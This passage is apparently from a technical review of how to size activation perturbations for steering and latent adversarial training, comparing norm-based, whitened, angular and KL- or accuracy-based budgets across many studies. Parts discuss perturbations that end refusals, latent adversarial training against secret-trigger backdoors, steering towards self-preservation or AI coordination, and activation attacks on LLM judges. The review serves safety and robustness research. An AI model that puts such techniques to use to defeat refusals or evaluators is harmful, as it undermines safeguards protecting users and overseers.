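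Dividing by the largest value anywhere in the prompt would be a poor choice. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measured the largest coordinate in two versions of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model, as a diagnostic, not as a unit for budgets. The largest coordinate was 17,536 in the standard version, at the first token, and 378 in a version with gated attention. A push of length 100 is 0.6% of the first number and 26% of the second, even if most tokens in the two versions have similar norms.

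In the only direct comparison covered here, a fixed perturbation length worked better than one scaled to each token's norm. Cho and colleagues trained a controller to choose one direction to amplify at each token in Gemma 2 2B. With a fixed coefficient, the model scored 49.75% on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, and 55.65% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they scaled the coefficient by each token's norm, the scores fell to 45.00% and 41.39%. The controller had learned to choose directions with the fixed coefficient, and they attribute the drop to changing it after training. A controller trained with the scaled coefficient might have done better.

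### How tightly norms cluster

If all tokens at a layer had nearly the same norm, it would hardly matter whether the budget was a fraction of the token's own norm or of the mean norm. We might expect norms to be similar because a squared norm is a sum of thousands of squared entries, and high and low entries tend to balance out in a large sum. If the entries were independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the standard deviation of the norm would be about 1/√(2n) of its mean for n entries, or 1.1% for 4,096 entries. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) tested this expectation and reports that norms concentrate in a thin shell.

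The entries of a real activation are not independent, so the spread of norms is wider than 1.1%, but it can still be small. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured this spread in eight models using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They ran 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and recorded the norm of the last token's activation at every layer.

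From layer 3 onwards, the norm's coefficient of variation never exceeded 8.5% in the four main models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B), and it was lowest in Qwen2.5-7B, at no more than 3.4%. Two of the other models varied more, with peaks of 12.8% in Gemma-2-2B and 14.6% in GPT-OSS-20B. In several models the norm varied more in the first three layers, where the coefficient reached 16.5% in Falcon-7B. So for last tokens in most of these models, a perturbation sized from the mean norm is within about 10% of the intended fraction for most prompts.

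These figures describe only one token per text. Aparin and Gaintseva compared three groups of tokens in texts from ten sources, including news, code and scientific papers, at three quarters of each model's depth. The table gives the coefficient of variation, averaged over the sources and rounded to whole percentages. Its rows are sorted from widest to narrowest spread across whole prompts.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Generated tokens |
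|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 479% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 365% | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 221% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 150% | 9% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 140% | 8% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 126% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 100% | 53% | 21% |

The two sets of measurements agree for last prompt tokens in the Llama and Qwen models. Tokens that the instruction-tuned models generate also have fairly uniform norms, which is reassuring for experimenters who perturb a model only during generation. Across whole prompts, however, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean or several times larger.

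Gemma's wide spread is harder to explain. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute it to the architecture, which also normalises after each block, but Dalili and colleagues never found a spread above 12.8% in Gemma-2-2B, which belongs to the same family. The choice of texts does not explain the difference either, because Gemma-2-9B-it shows a spread of 51% on TruthfulQA too. Model size, instruction tuning or the exact position of the last token might explain it, but until someone checks, a mean norm for Gemma is a weak basis for a budget.

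### Tokens that distort the mean

The large spread across whole prompts comes mostly from a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that tokens with extreme activations are almost always the first in the prompt, or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same transformation to it in every prompt, which lets training push its activation towards an extreme value. In some attention heads, delimiters also attend mainly to themselves, regardless of what came before.

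One token with a very large norm can distort the average. Suppose a prompt has 99 tokens with a norm of 20 and a first token with a norm of 2,000. The mean is 39.8, almost twice the norm of every ordinary token, and the coefficient of variation is 495%, close to the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. A push set at 10% of the mean is about 20% of each ordinary token's norm but only 0.2% of the first token's. The median norm is 20, so a push set at 10% of the median would be the intended size for 99 of the 100 tokens.

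In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured a mean norm of 1,577 for Qwen3-1.7B over all prompt tokens, including the fixed ones from the chat template. A push of 1,000 is 63% of that mean and, if it is at right angles to the activation, should make the activation 1.18 times as long, but the measured ratio was 1.57. They attribute the gap to the lower norms of the tokens the model writes, which average about 840. The same push is 119% of 840, nearly twice the percentage calculated from the prompt mean, and the predicted ratio becomes 1.55.

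Leaving the first token and the chat template out of the average would remove much of the distortion. Scaling by each token's own norm avoids the average altogether, but it makes the absolute perturbations to the highest-norm tokens very large. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, so rotating its activation by several degrees could affect every later token. A report that uses a relative budget should therefore state which tokens were perturbed and which were included in any average norm.

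### Whether the whole norm is too long a yardstick

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with directions for emotions such as fear, argues against using the activation norm as a unit. At the layers it steers, mean norms run from about 244 to 391, while the average difference between activations for emotional and neutral inputs is only 33 to 59 long. A push as long as the mean norm (c = 1) would be roughly seven times as long as that difference, and the paper predicts that it would produce broken text instead of a graded change in behaviour.

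Choosing a smaller c partly addresses this. A fraction of one seventh (about 0.14) reduces the push to the size of the natural contrast, and the pushes of 9% to 14% in *Rule vs. Consequence* are already near that fraction. Most values of c in the sweep by Xenos and colleagues would be above it if the ratio of natural contrast to activation norm is similar in their models.

A smaller fraction c does not solve the whole problem, because the norm measures how far an activation is from zero, not how much activations differ from one another. If activations at a layer vary widely along one direction and hardly at all along another, a relative budget still allows a push of the same size along either, such as 14% of the norm, even though that push may be ordinary along the first and unlike anything the model normally produces along the second.

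## The view that a budget should follow the shape of the activations

A limit on the length of δ, whether raw or relative, is the same in every direction, even though activations vary more in some directions than in others. The permitted endpoints form a ball around the activation, a shape that Sheshadri and colleagues call "arguably unnatural" for latent perturbations. The alternative is to permit large perturbations in directions where activations vary a lot and only small ones where they vary little.

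### The same length in two directions

Suppose the activations at some layer have two independent entries, each normally distributed around zero. The first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 1.

A push of length 5 along the first axis moves an activation by half a standard deviation. If it starts from the centre, it ends at (5, 0), and about 62% of natural activations lie at least that far out along the first axis. The same push along the second axis ends at (0, 5), five standard deviations from the centre, and fewer than one natural activation in a million lies at least that far out along that axis.

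During training, the later layers received many activations like those the first push produces and almost none like those the second produces. If the second push stops the model from refusing, it is hard to tell whether the refusal was weak or the later layers were processing activations unlike any from training.

Whitening corrects for this by dividing each direction by its natural spread. In the example, the bound on a push δ = (δ₁, δ₂) becomes

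$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\delta_1}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\delta_2}{1}\right)^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The push along the first axis now has size 0.5, and the push along the second has size 5. With ε = 1, the permitted region is an ellipse that reaches 10 units along the first axis and 1 unit along the second.

Dividing each entry by its standard deviation is enough only when the entries vary independently. If two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, they nearly always rise and fall together. A push of length 1 that raises both equally is 0.7 standard deviations in its direction, while a push of length 1 that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount is 7 standard deviations in its direction. Entry-by-entry division gives both pushes a size of 1.

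Full whitening uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of entries varies together. The bound is

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta} \le \varepsilon$$

Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to find axes along which the activations are uncorrelated, and then divide by the spread along each axis.

The covariance has to be estimated from a sample, which may be too small to measure the spread in every direction. A thousand activations can vary along at most 999 directions. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, the measured spread is zero along the other 3,097, and whitening would divide by zero. The experimenter can forbid pushes along those directions, leave them out of the calculation or assume some minimum spread. The choice matters a great deal in a worst-case search, because leaving the directions out lets PGD push without limit along thousands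 of directions.

### Two tests in latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues tried the entry-by-entry version in LAT. They kept an ordinary norm limit on the perturbation that PGD optimised, but multiplied each entry by that neuron's standard deviation in the current batch before adding it to the activations. They set a minimum for this multiplier so that neurons with little variation could still be perturbed. They compared this scaling with the ordinary limit on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7b-chat, and found no clear difference.

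The shape might not have mattered here for several reasons. The method ignored correlations between neurons. The researchers also clipped perturbed activations, which removed some of the least natural parts of the round ball. Finally, they judged the trained models by performance on ordinary data and resistance to backdoors and unfamiliar attacks, and two training limits can produce equally good models even if one is a much better measure of robustness.

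Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with PCA by training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They computed the principal components from activations on Harry Potter text and on a rewritten version with generic details. They then ran PGD in the whitened coordinates and converted each perturbation back before adding it to the residual stream. They report weaker unlearning but less of a tradeoff with general ability.

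However, they also changed the training method in the same experiment, by adding a low-rank adapter (a set of small trainable matrices) to all the linear parts of the model. The table compares the two experiments. The familiarity score measures how much knowledge of the books the model's completions reveal, so lower is better.

| Measure | Round ball: no LAT | Round ball: LAT | Whitened, with adapter: no LAT | Whitened, with adapter: LAT |
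|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.6% | 43.9% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| Familiarity, Spanish prompts | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| Familiarity, plot summary in prompt | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.130 | 0.119 |

The two LAT models have almost the same MMLU score, 43.9% and 44.0%, so the tradeoff looks smaller with whitening mainly because the model trained without LAT scored lower in the second experiment. Whitening cannot explain that lower score, because the models trained without LAT received no perturbations. The adapter or some other change in training must be responsible.

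The loss of unlearning is clearer. With a plot summary in the prompt, LAT cut familiarity by two thirds in the first experiment and by 8% in the second. The whitened search may have found weaker perturbations that had little effect on either forgetting or general ability. The adapter could also have limited what the model learned from them. Separating these explanations would require running the round ball with the adapter.

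### Limiting where the activation ends up

The bounds so far limit the push. One can instead limit its endpoint, so that an activation near the edge of the natural range has less room to move outwards than one at the centre. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, do this to choose a steering coefficient for each token. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour, and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ after using PCA to reduce the number of dimensions. For a steering vector v, they then pick the largest coefficient α that satisfies

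$$(h + \alpha v - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h + \alpha v - \mu) \le \varepsilon^2$$

The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from the mean in whitened units. They set ε at the 95th percentile of the distances in the sample, so 95% of the natural examples pass. Because the condition is quadratic in α, they can solve it exactly. If no amount of the vector brings the activation inside the limit, they use the α that brings it closest.

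The method had a higher average steering score over seven datasets than fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 in all six models tested. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.59, against 0.26 for a coefficient of 1.5. Vogels and colleagues also report that it gave the best compromise between steering and plausible text. The result supports adapting the strength to the token, but it is weaker evidence for the ellipsoid, because the method also skips layers where the steering vector separates the examples poorly, and because a spherical limit on the endpoint, adapted to each token in the same way, might have done as well.

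Xenos and colleagues use the shape of the activations to choose the direction of a push but not its strength. They choose the direction using the covariance within each class of examples, and set the strength as a fraction of the token's norm.

An ellipsoid may not be the right shape either. If natural activations lay on a ring, an ellipsoid fitted to them would include the empty middle, and its centre would count as the most typical point. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a real case of curvature, in which a model predicts numbers from a normal distribution and the corresponding activations follow a curve as the distribution's mean changes. When the researchers pushed activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions had too wide a spread by the time their mean reached 500. Pushes that followed the curve kept the spread close to its usual size.

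*Why Steering Works* (2026) includes this idea in a general model of steering. It assumes that a model's abilities decline as a push moves the activation away from the surface on which natural activations lie. The decline is slow for pushes along the surface and fast for pushes across it. On a curved surface, the directions along it change from place to place, so one covariance matrix for the whole layer cannot describe them all.

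### The gap between two sets of examples

A simpler way to tie a budget to natural variation is to measure the distance between the average activations of two contrasting sets of examples. If μ_A is the average activation on frightening pictures and μ_B the average on neutral ones, the contrast gap is ‖μ_A − μ_B‖. The length of a perturbation can then be given as a multiple of this gap.

*FearCaut-Qwen* uses this unit instead of the activation norm, which is about seven times as long as the gap at the three steered layers.

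Even a push of one gap was too strong. The model sorted pictures into four emotional categories. Without steering, it labelled 5% of the validation pictures as fear, with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the four categories) of 61%. A push of one gap towards fear raised the share of fear labels to 18%, but balanced accuracy fell to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. For fear, only a push of half a gap, in either direction, met the study's rule for a usable strength. No tested strength met the rule for sadness, where even the smallest push towards it, also half a gap, made the model label nearly every picture as sad.

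The failure at one gap is surprising, because the push is no longer than a difference that occurs in ordinary use. The number of layers may explain it. If the study pushed at all three layers at once, as its set-up suggests, the pushes add up in the residual stream. Half a gap at each layer adds up to roughly one and a half gaps by the third layer, and one gap at each layer to roughly three. Anyone giving a budget in gaps should therefore also state how many layers receive a push.

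A push of half a gap still had a large effect on a different task. The study used the fear direction on a system that judges whether buildings are safe after an earthquake, and the share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose from 27% to 76%. A random direction of the same length had no significant effect. The push was only about 7% of the activation norm at each layer.

The unit's main weakness is that the gap depends on the examples. Suppose the examples come in pairs, the two activations in every pair differ by the same length ℓ, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Then

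$$\|v\| = \ell \times (\text{average cosine between each difference and } v)$$

If every pair differs in the same direction, the gap equals ℓ. If the average cosine is 0.3, the gap is only 0.3ℓ, because most of each difference cancels out in the average. So a small gap can come from inconsistent examples, in which case a push the size of the gap is much smaller than the difference within any single pair.

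*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that agreement in direction among the example pairs predicted whether steering would work. It attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistent directions, and little to inconsistent lengths. Anyone who uses the gap as a unit should therefore also report how well the pairs agree in direction.

The gap is also only a length, so a worst-case search limited to one gap still covers a ball that extends equally in every direction, with a radius taken from the data. Nor does the gap account for the spread within each set. In the two-dimensional example, two sets with centres 5 units apart overlap heavily if the gap lies along the first axis and hardly at all if it lies along the second.

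### Budgets in degrees

Since the next block normalises its input and mostly responds to its direction, one can also state a budget as the largest angle by which a perturbation may turn the activation:

$$\arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right) \le \theta$$

Vu and Nguyen argue for steering by rotation on these grounds. They choose a plane in activation space that contains the direction for a behaviour such as refusal, and rotate each activation to a chosen angle in that plane. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused a request for a website that spreads false information when steered to 20 degrees, complied at 200 degrees and suggested a responsible alternative at 300 degrees. These angles are positions in the plane, so they do not measure how far each activation turned.

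Different operations on an activation can be compared by the angle through which they rotate it. Vu and Nguyen point out that, if the norm is held constant, adding a vector rotates the activation towards that vector by less than 180 degrees, and removing a direction rotates the activation until it is at 90 degrees to that direction.

An angular budget still doesn't follow the shape of the activations, because it permits a cone around the activation that is equally wide in every direction, however much activations naturally vary in each. The angle also depends on where zero is. Suppose all activations at a layer share a common component of length 100 and differ from it by about 10, in unrelated directions. Two natural activations are then only about 8 degrees apart, so a turn of 8 degrees is as large a change as replacing one text's activation with another's. In a layer without the common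 component, the same turn would be a minor change.

Aparin and Gaintseva, who measured how much activation norms vary between tokens on ten corpora, also tested whether steering should preserve the norm. They steered seven models towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and less toxic text. They measured steering strength by the cosine between the steered activation and the steering direction, with target cosines from 0.1 to 0.7.

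One experiment added the same vector to every token's activation, with its length chosen to reach the target cosine on average. A second version also restored each activation to its original norm afterward. The two versions gave similar steering and text quality, so restoring the norm brought no clear benefit.

In another, they chose the push separately for each token, so that every token reached the target exactly. Addition and rotation then produce activations that differ only in norm. The table gives the geometry for an activation that starts at a right angle to the steering direction.

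| Target cosine | Turn | Length of push, as share of norm | Norm after addition | Norm after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 10% | 1.01 times original | unchanged |
| 0.3 | 17° | 31% | 1.05 times original | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 30° | 58% | 1.15 times original | unchanged |
| 0.7 | 44° | 98% | 1.40 times original | unchanged |

At low targets, the two methods performed similarly. At high targets, rotation raised perplexity and lowered MMLU scores much more than the other method did, even though it preserved the norm. Making the rotated activations 20% longer improved perplexity, which also suggests that preserving the norm is not enough to preserve performance.

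They also rotated every token by the same angle, which preserved the norm but, at high strengths, harmed perplexity far more than applying a constant push and then restoring the norm. The effect on perplexity therefore also depends on how the rotation is distributed across tokens.

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that direction controls the intended behaviour while the norm affects how stable the text is, and that strict norm preservation is not always the right constraint. They recommend describing steering by both the angle and the change in norm. A worst-case budget also needs to limit both, because a limit on the angle alone would let a search make the activation a hundred times longer if its direction stayed nearly the same.

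### Natural spread and what the model uses

This view assumes that unusual perturbations are the ones to restrict. But the model may be very sensitive to a direction along which activations vary little, or insensitive to one along which they vary a lot.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) works out a simple case in which the two do go together. The model in this case fits a normal distribution to its data, and its loss grows as a point becomes less probable. The worst perturbation of a given L2 length is

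$$\delta^* = (\lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}(x - \mu)$$

where x is the original point, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number set by the permitted length. With variances of 100 and 1, as in the earlier example, and λ = 2, the formula multiplies the point's distance from the mean by 1/199 along the broad axis and by 1 along the narrow one. Under a round budget, the attack goes almost entirely into the direction with little natural variation. But this model reacts to improbable points by definition, and a language model may not.

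Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed activations in the middle of the smallest GPT-2 on about two million tokens of web text and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Some perturbations pointed in completely random directions. Others were differences between two random vectors drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so they lay mostly along directions in which activations naturally vary a lot. At equal length, the second kind changed the output more on average.

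Whitening would rank these perturbations in the opposite order. A completely random perturbation has much of its length in directions where activations hardly vary, so its whitened size is large, yet it had less effect. Aparin and Gaintseva found a similar pattern in newer models. They kept the norm and the cosine with the steering direction fixed, and turned the rest of the activation towards other directions. Random directions raised perplexity least, and principal components, along which activations vary widely, raised it most.

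This means a whitened budget allows the longest pushes in the directions where the model tends to react most to a push of a given length. That is not a problem if the aim is to stay among natural states, since a large natural difference should have a large effect. But two pushes of equal whitened size can have very unequal effects. This pattern holds only on average, so the single most damaging direction could still be one in which activations vary little.

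Lee and Heimersheim also offer some support for using a covariance matrix to describe the shape. Differences between two real activations had almost the same average effect as the random differences that matched only the covariance, so any further structure in the activations barely changed that average.

A stronger objection is that a whitened budget can nearly exclude the perturbations a worst-case test is meant to find. Suppose a rare phrase triggers a backdoor in a model. If the phrase never appears in the sample used to measure the spread, the sampled activations may barely vary along the direction that carries its signal. A whitened budget would then allow almost none of the perturbation needed to reveal the backdoor.

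Sheshadri and colleagues used a search in ordinary L2 balls to remove backdoors from five models that gave harmful answers after a secret trigger. Without knowledge of the trigger, ordinary preference training had little success, but adding LAT worked on all five models. A whitened search might have worked too, but the result shows the value of testing states that ordinary prompts do not reach. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that LAT can make up for failures developers have not found because it is free to reach states that no real input produces.

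An experimenter can keep that freedom and still use the natural spread of the activations by searching in a round ball, then reporting both the length and the whitened size of the perturbation found. If a perturbation of half a standard deviation is enough to end a refusal, some ordinary prompt may well produce a similar state. If it takes 50 standard deviations, the test has still found a failure, but triggering it may require a very unusual input or direct access to the activations.

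## The view that a budget should be stated by its effects

A fourth approach is to run the model with the perturbation and measure what changes, whereas an experimenter can calculate a perturbation's length, its share of the activation norm and its size in standard deviations without running the rest of the model. On this view, two perturbations are equally large if they do equal collateral damage, meaning damage to anything other than the behaviour under test. A budget might then allow any perturbation that lowers the model's score on a test of general knowledge by at most 3 points.

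A budget stated by its effects has a meaning outside activation space. Most people can judge a 3-point drop in a test score, but few can say whether a push of 14% of the norm is large. Such a budget also helps show whether removing a refusal is useful in practice. If a model stops refusing only when it can no longer write sensible text, whoever removed the refusal has gained little.

A perturbation can change a behaviour as intended and still do a lot of harm to the model's other abilities. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports a steering method that changed the target behaviours in two Llama models but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the 70-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 46% on the 8-billion-parameter one. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt changed it modestly and left accuracy unchanged.

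### Steering up to a fixed loss

Raj turned this idea into a three-step procedure for choosing a steering strength. The study covers Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and seven behaviours: flattery, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, self-preservation, preferring immediate reward and coordinating with other AI systems.

1. Choose the layer by behaviour alone. Raj scans every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, then tries nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. The winner is the layer where the best push up and the best push down add up to the largest change.
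2. Choose the coefficient under a limit on capability loss. At the chosen layer, Raj measures accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a text). The coefficient with the largest behavioural gain wins, provided that all three tests stay within the limit. A coefficient of zero is allowed.
3. Freeze the layer and coefficient, and test them on new questions. If they fail, there is no second choice.

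In symbols, a coefficient α is acceptable when

$$\min_k \, L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where L_k(α) is a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on test k. Here ε is a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, not a length.

The chosen layers fell within layers 11–13 of 32 in Llama 2, 12–16 in Llama 3.1, 13–15 in Mistral and 17–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The first three ranges lie 35–52% of the way through the model, and Qwen2.5's lies 63–70% of the way through. Layers were chosen without considering capability, so another layer might give nearly the same behavioural change with less loss of capability.

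Raj also reports each chosen push as a fraction of the mean activation norm, the relative strength η, but sets no limit on it.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 settings. A push passes if, on new questions, it still changes the behaviour and stays within the capability limit.

| Allowed loss | Settings with a non-zero push | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
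| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all the distinct pushes, the average behavioural gain was nearly the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 pushes still moved the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit on all three tests.

Some of those failures may be due more to the tests being too small than to any damage, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a push changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the lower confidence bound lies about one point below the measured change, so the push fails a 1-point limit about half the time. Choosing the strongest push that passes also favours pushes that passed by luck. An experimenter can therefore set the length of a push exactly,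 but can't set a budget in points of accuracy much more finely than the noise in the test allows.

### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj then checked the pushes chosen under the 3-point limit on tests not used to choose them. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, over three times the loss allowed on the protected tests. Each model answered only 64 of the GSM8K problems, so individual results are noisy. The drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings.

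The format may explain part of the gap. A multiple-choice answer depends on one steered prediction, while a worked solution depends on hundreds, and an error in one can cause errors in the rest.

The relative strength η tracked damage that the protected tests missed. Across the 56 settings, its rank correlation with the damage to text prediction was 0.82, and its correlation with the loss on GSM8K was 0.57. A length has faults as a budget, but it doesn't depend on which tests the experimenter chooses.

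The intended behaviour also did not always carry over to free writing. Raj chose the pushes using two-option questions, then let the models write freely. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Pushed down | No push | Pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

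Flattery changed as intended. Refusal fell when pushed down but did not rise when pushed up, and hallucination rose slightly whether pushed up or down. A multiple-choice test could not have detected that some of Llama 3.1's answers were still running after 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when the model was pushed away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when it was pushed towards hallucination.

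### Counting smaller changes with KL divergence

A benchmark registers a change only when it alters an answer. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more sensitive, because it compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the perturbation. If p(y) is the original probability of token y and q(y) is its probability afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

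The KL divergence is zero only if the perturbation leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a model gives two words a probability of 50% each and a perturbation moves them to 71% and 29%, the divergence is 0.1. Off-target KL is the average divergence on prompts unrelated to the behaviour being tested.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use off-target KL as the budget for comparing a steering vector with random directions. They object to the usual control, a random push of equal length, because two pushes of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. Instead, they search for the coefficient for each direction that brings off-target KL on neutral prompts to between 0.09 and 0.11, without using the target behaviour to choose it.

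Their main test used a direction against flattery at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The direction moved the margin between the two possible answers by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions at the same KL moved it as far, but they moved it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. Raj ran a similar control, matching random directions to within 10% of the steering vector's KL on 48 prompts from the other six behaviours. The average effect of these random directions was close to zero in every model.

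The two results may be more consistent than they seem. A random direction is as likely to point towards a behaviour as away from it, so any effect proportional to the push should average out. The 1.12 that Luo and colleagues found probably comes from disruption that favours one answer whichever way the push points. Raj averages over pushes meant to raise a behaviour and pushes meant to lower it, and counts movement in the intended direction as positive. Disruption that always favours the same answer would therefore largely cancel in Raj's average.

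Luo and colleagues also built controls from the same example pairs by flipping the sign of each pair's difference at random. Four of these 320 directions beat the original. All four pointed largely the same way as the original, with cosines above 0.8, and a quarter of the 320 had cosines above 0.5. Flipping signs at random therefore does not reliably remove the direction that the control is supposed to lack.

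Matching KL can strengthen such partial matches. Suppose the output responds to the steering direction v but hardly at all to another direction w. A mixture of the two with a cosine of 0.3 to v has little effect at the same length as v. Matching KL means making the mixture about 3.3 times as long, which restores almost all of the component along v. This may be why directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the original direction's effect.

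The steering vector failed Luo and colleagues' full preregistered test, which required it to beat all three kinds of control both on average and on the items where it worked worst. A direction for switching from English to French passed in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so the standard can be met.

They warn that matched KL "fixes an operating point rather than a dose". Off-target KL grew roughly with the square of the coefficient, but the behavioural effect was not proportional to the square root of KL, so a result at a KL of 0.1 does not predict the result at 0.2. The KL value also depends on the neutral prompts, the number of tokens counted and the model.

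### The shape of an equal-effect budget

The square law follows from calculus. KL is zero when δ is zero and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there, and for small perturbations

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

The matrix J describes how a small change at the chosen layer alters the model's final vector. The Fisher information matrix H describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in that vector. A limit on KL therefore allows an ellipsoid of perturbations, as whitening does, but its axes depend on the model's sensitivity instead of how its activations vary. This answers the objection that natural spread and sensitivity can differ.

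In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this ellipsoid and found it extremely elongated. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of G was on the order of 10 million times the smallest. Two pushes with the same predicted KL could therefore differ in length by a factor of about 3,000, the square root of that ratio.

They used G to find the push that changes a chosen concept with the least disturbance elsewhere. The concepts were three changes of verb ending, such as "run" to "runs". For each method, they adjusted the strength until the new ending reached a set probability, then removed the verb forms from the possible next tokens and measured KL on the rest. Typical steering methods caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much off-target KL as this push in GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 to 3.6 times as much in the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

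Wang and colleagues also ran their method with G replaced by the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. This made off-target KL 1.3 times as high in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama and 2.5 times in Qwen, so the geometry accounts for part of the gain. At the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models, the geometry made no significant difference. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) had already reported lower off-target KL from a related correction at a model's final layer.

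Target and collateral change are easy to separate for verb endings, because the target is a short list of tokens. They are harder to separate for refusal and honesty, which affect whole answers. The formula also holds only near δ = 0, so an experimenter with a large budget has to measure KL directly.

### Anchoring a budget to changes in wording

Another way to make an effect meaningful is to find a change of wording that has the same effect. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) did this in *PerturbScore* for BERT models that classify film reviews and news. They replaced some words in a text and recorded how far the classifier's output shifted. They then ran PGD on the word embeddings under an L2 bound, raising the bound in steps of 0.01 until the output shifted by the same amount. They treated that bound as the continuous equivalent of the word change and trained a second network to predict it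 from the text.

One of their examples shows why counting the replaced words would not be enough. In a news item about a battery recall, five carefully chosen replacements moved BERT from 100% confidence in "science and technology" to 81% in "business". Five random replacements left it 90% confident in the original label.

A budget can also be compared, more crudely, with the distances between word embeddings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that the embeddings of the two closest tokens in a very small BERT differ by 0.030 in L∞ norm, which is 30 times the budget of 0.001 that the paper tests. A perturbation within that budget is therefore too small to turn one token into another, but the comparison doesn't show how the perturbation affects the model.

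Nobody appears to have repeated the matching experiment for the refusals or honesty of a chat model. More recent work supplies parts of it.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a perturbation. They had a model write an answer under an instruction, such as to flatter the user, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect. It was large on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas ordinary steering changes the activations equally at every token. An experimenter could use the size of this difference as a budget.

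Heyman and Vandeputte instead matched side effects by setting each steering method to the strength at which its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. They then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait. On three models, ordinary steering at one layer scored 29 to 35 out of 100, while prompting scored 72 to 96. A method that acts at every layer and learns to imitate the prompt scored 84 to 96, more than prompting on each model.

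*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to attacks on language models that grade other models' answers. It compares manipulating text with manipulating activations when both attacks must preserve the judge's ranking of answers to the same minimum degree. At that minimum, the activation attack still shifted the scores 45–60% more than the text attack did.

The closest thing to a conversion table comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and steered it towards the same persona. The two influences added up in the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona:

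$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{k}$$

Here m is the strength of the push and N is the number of examples. The constants a, b, γ and k come from fitting the data, with k below 1 because each further example adds less. The fitted formula's predictions of how many examples it takes for the persona to take over had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers.

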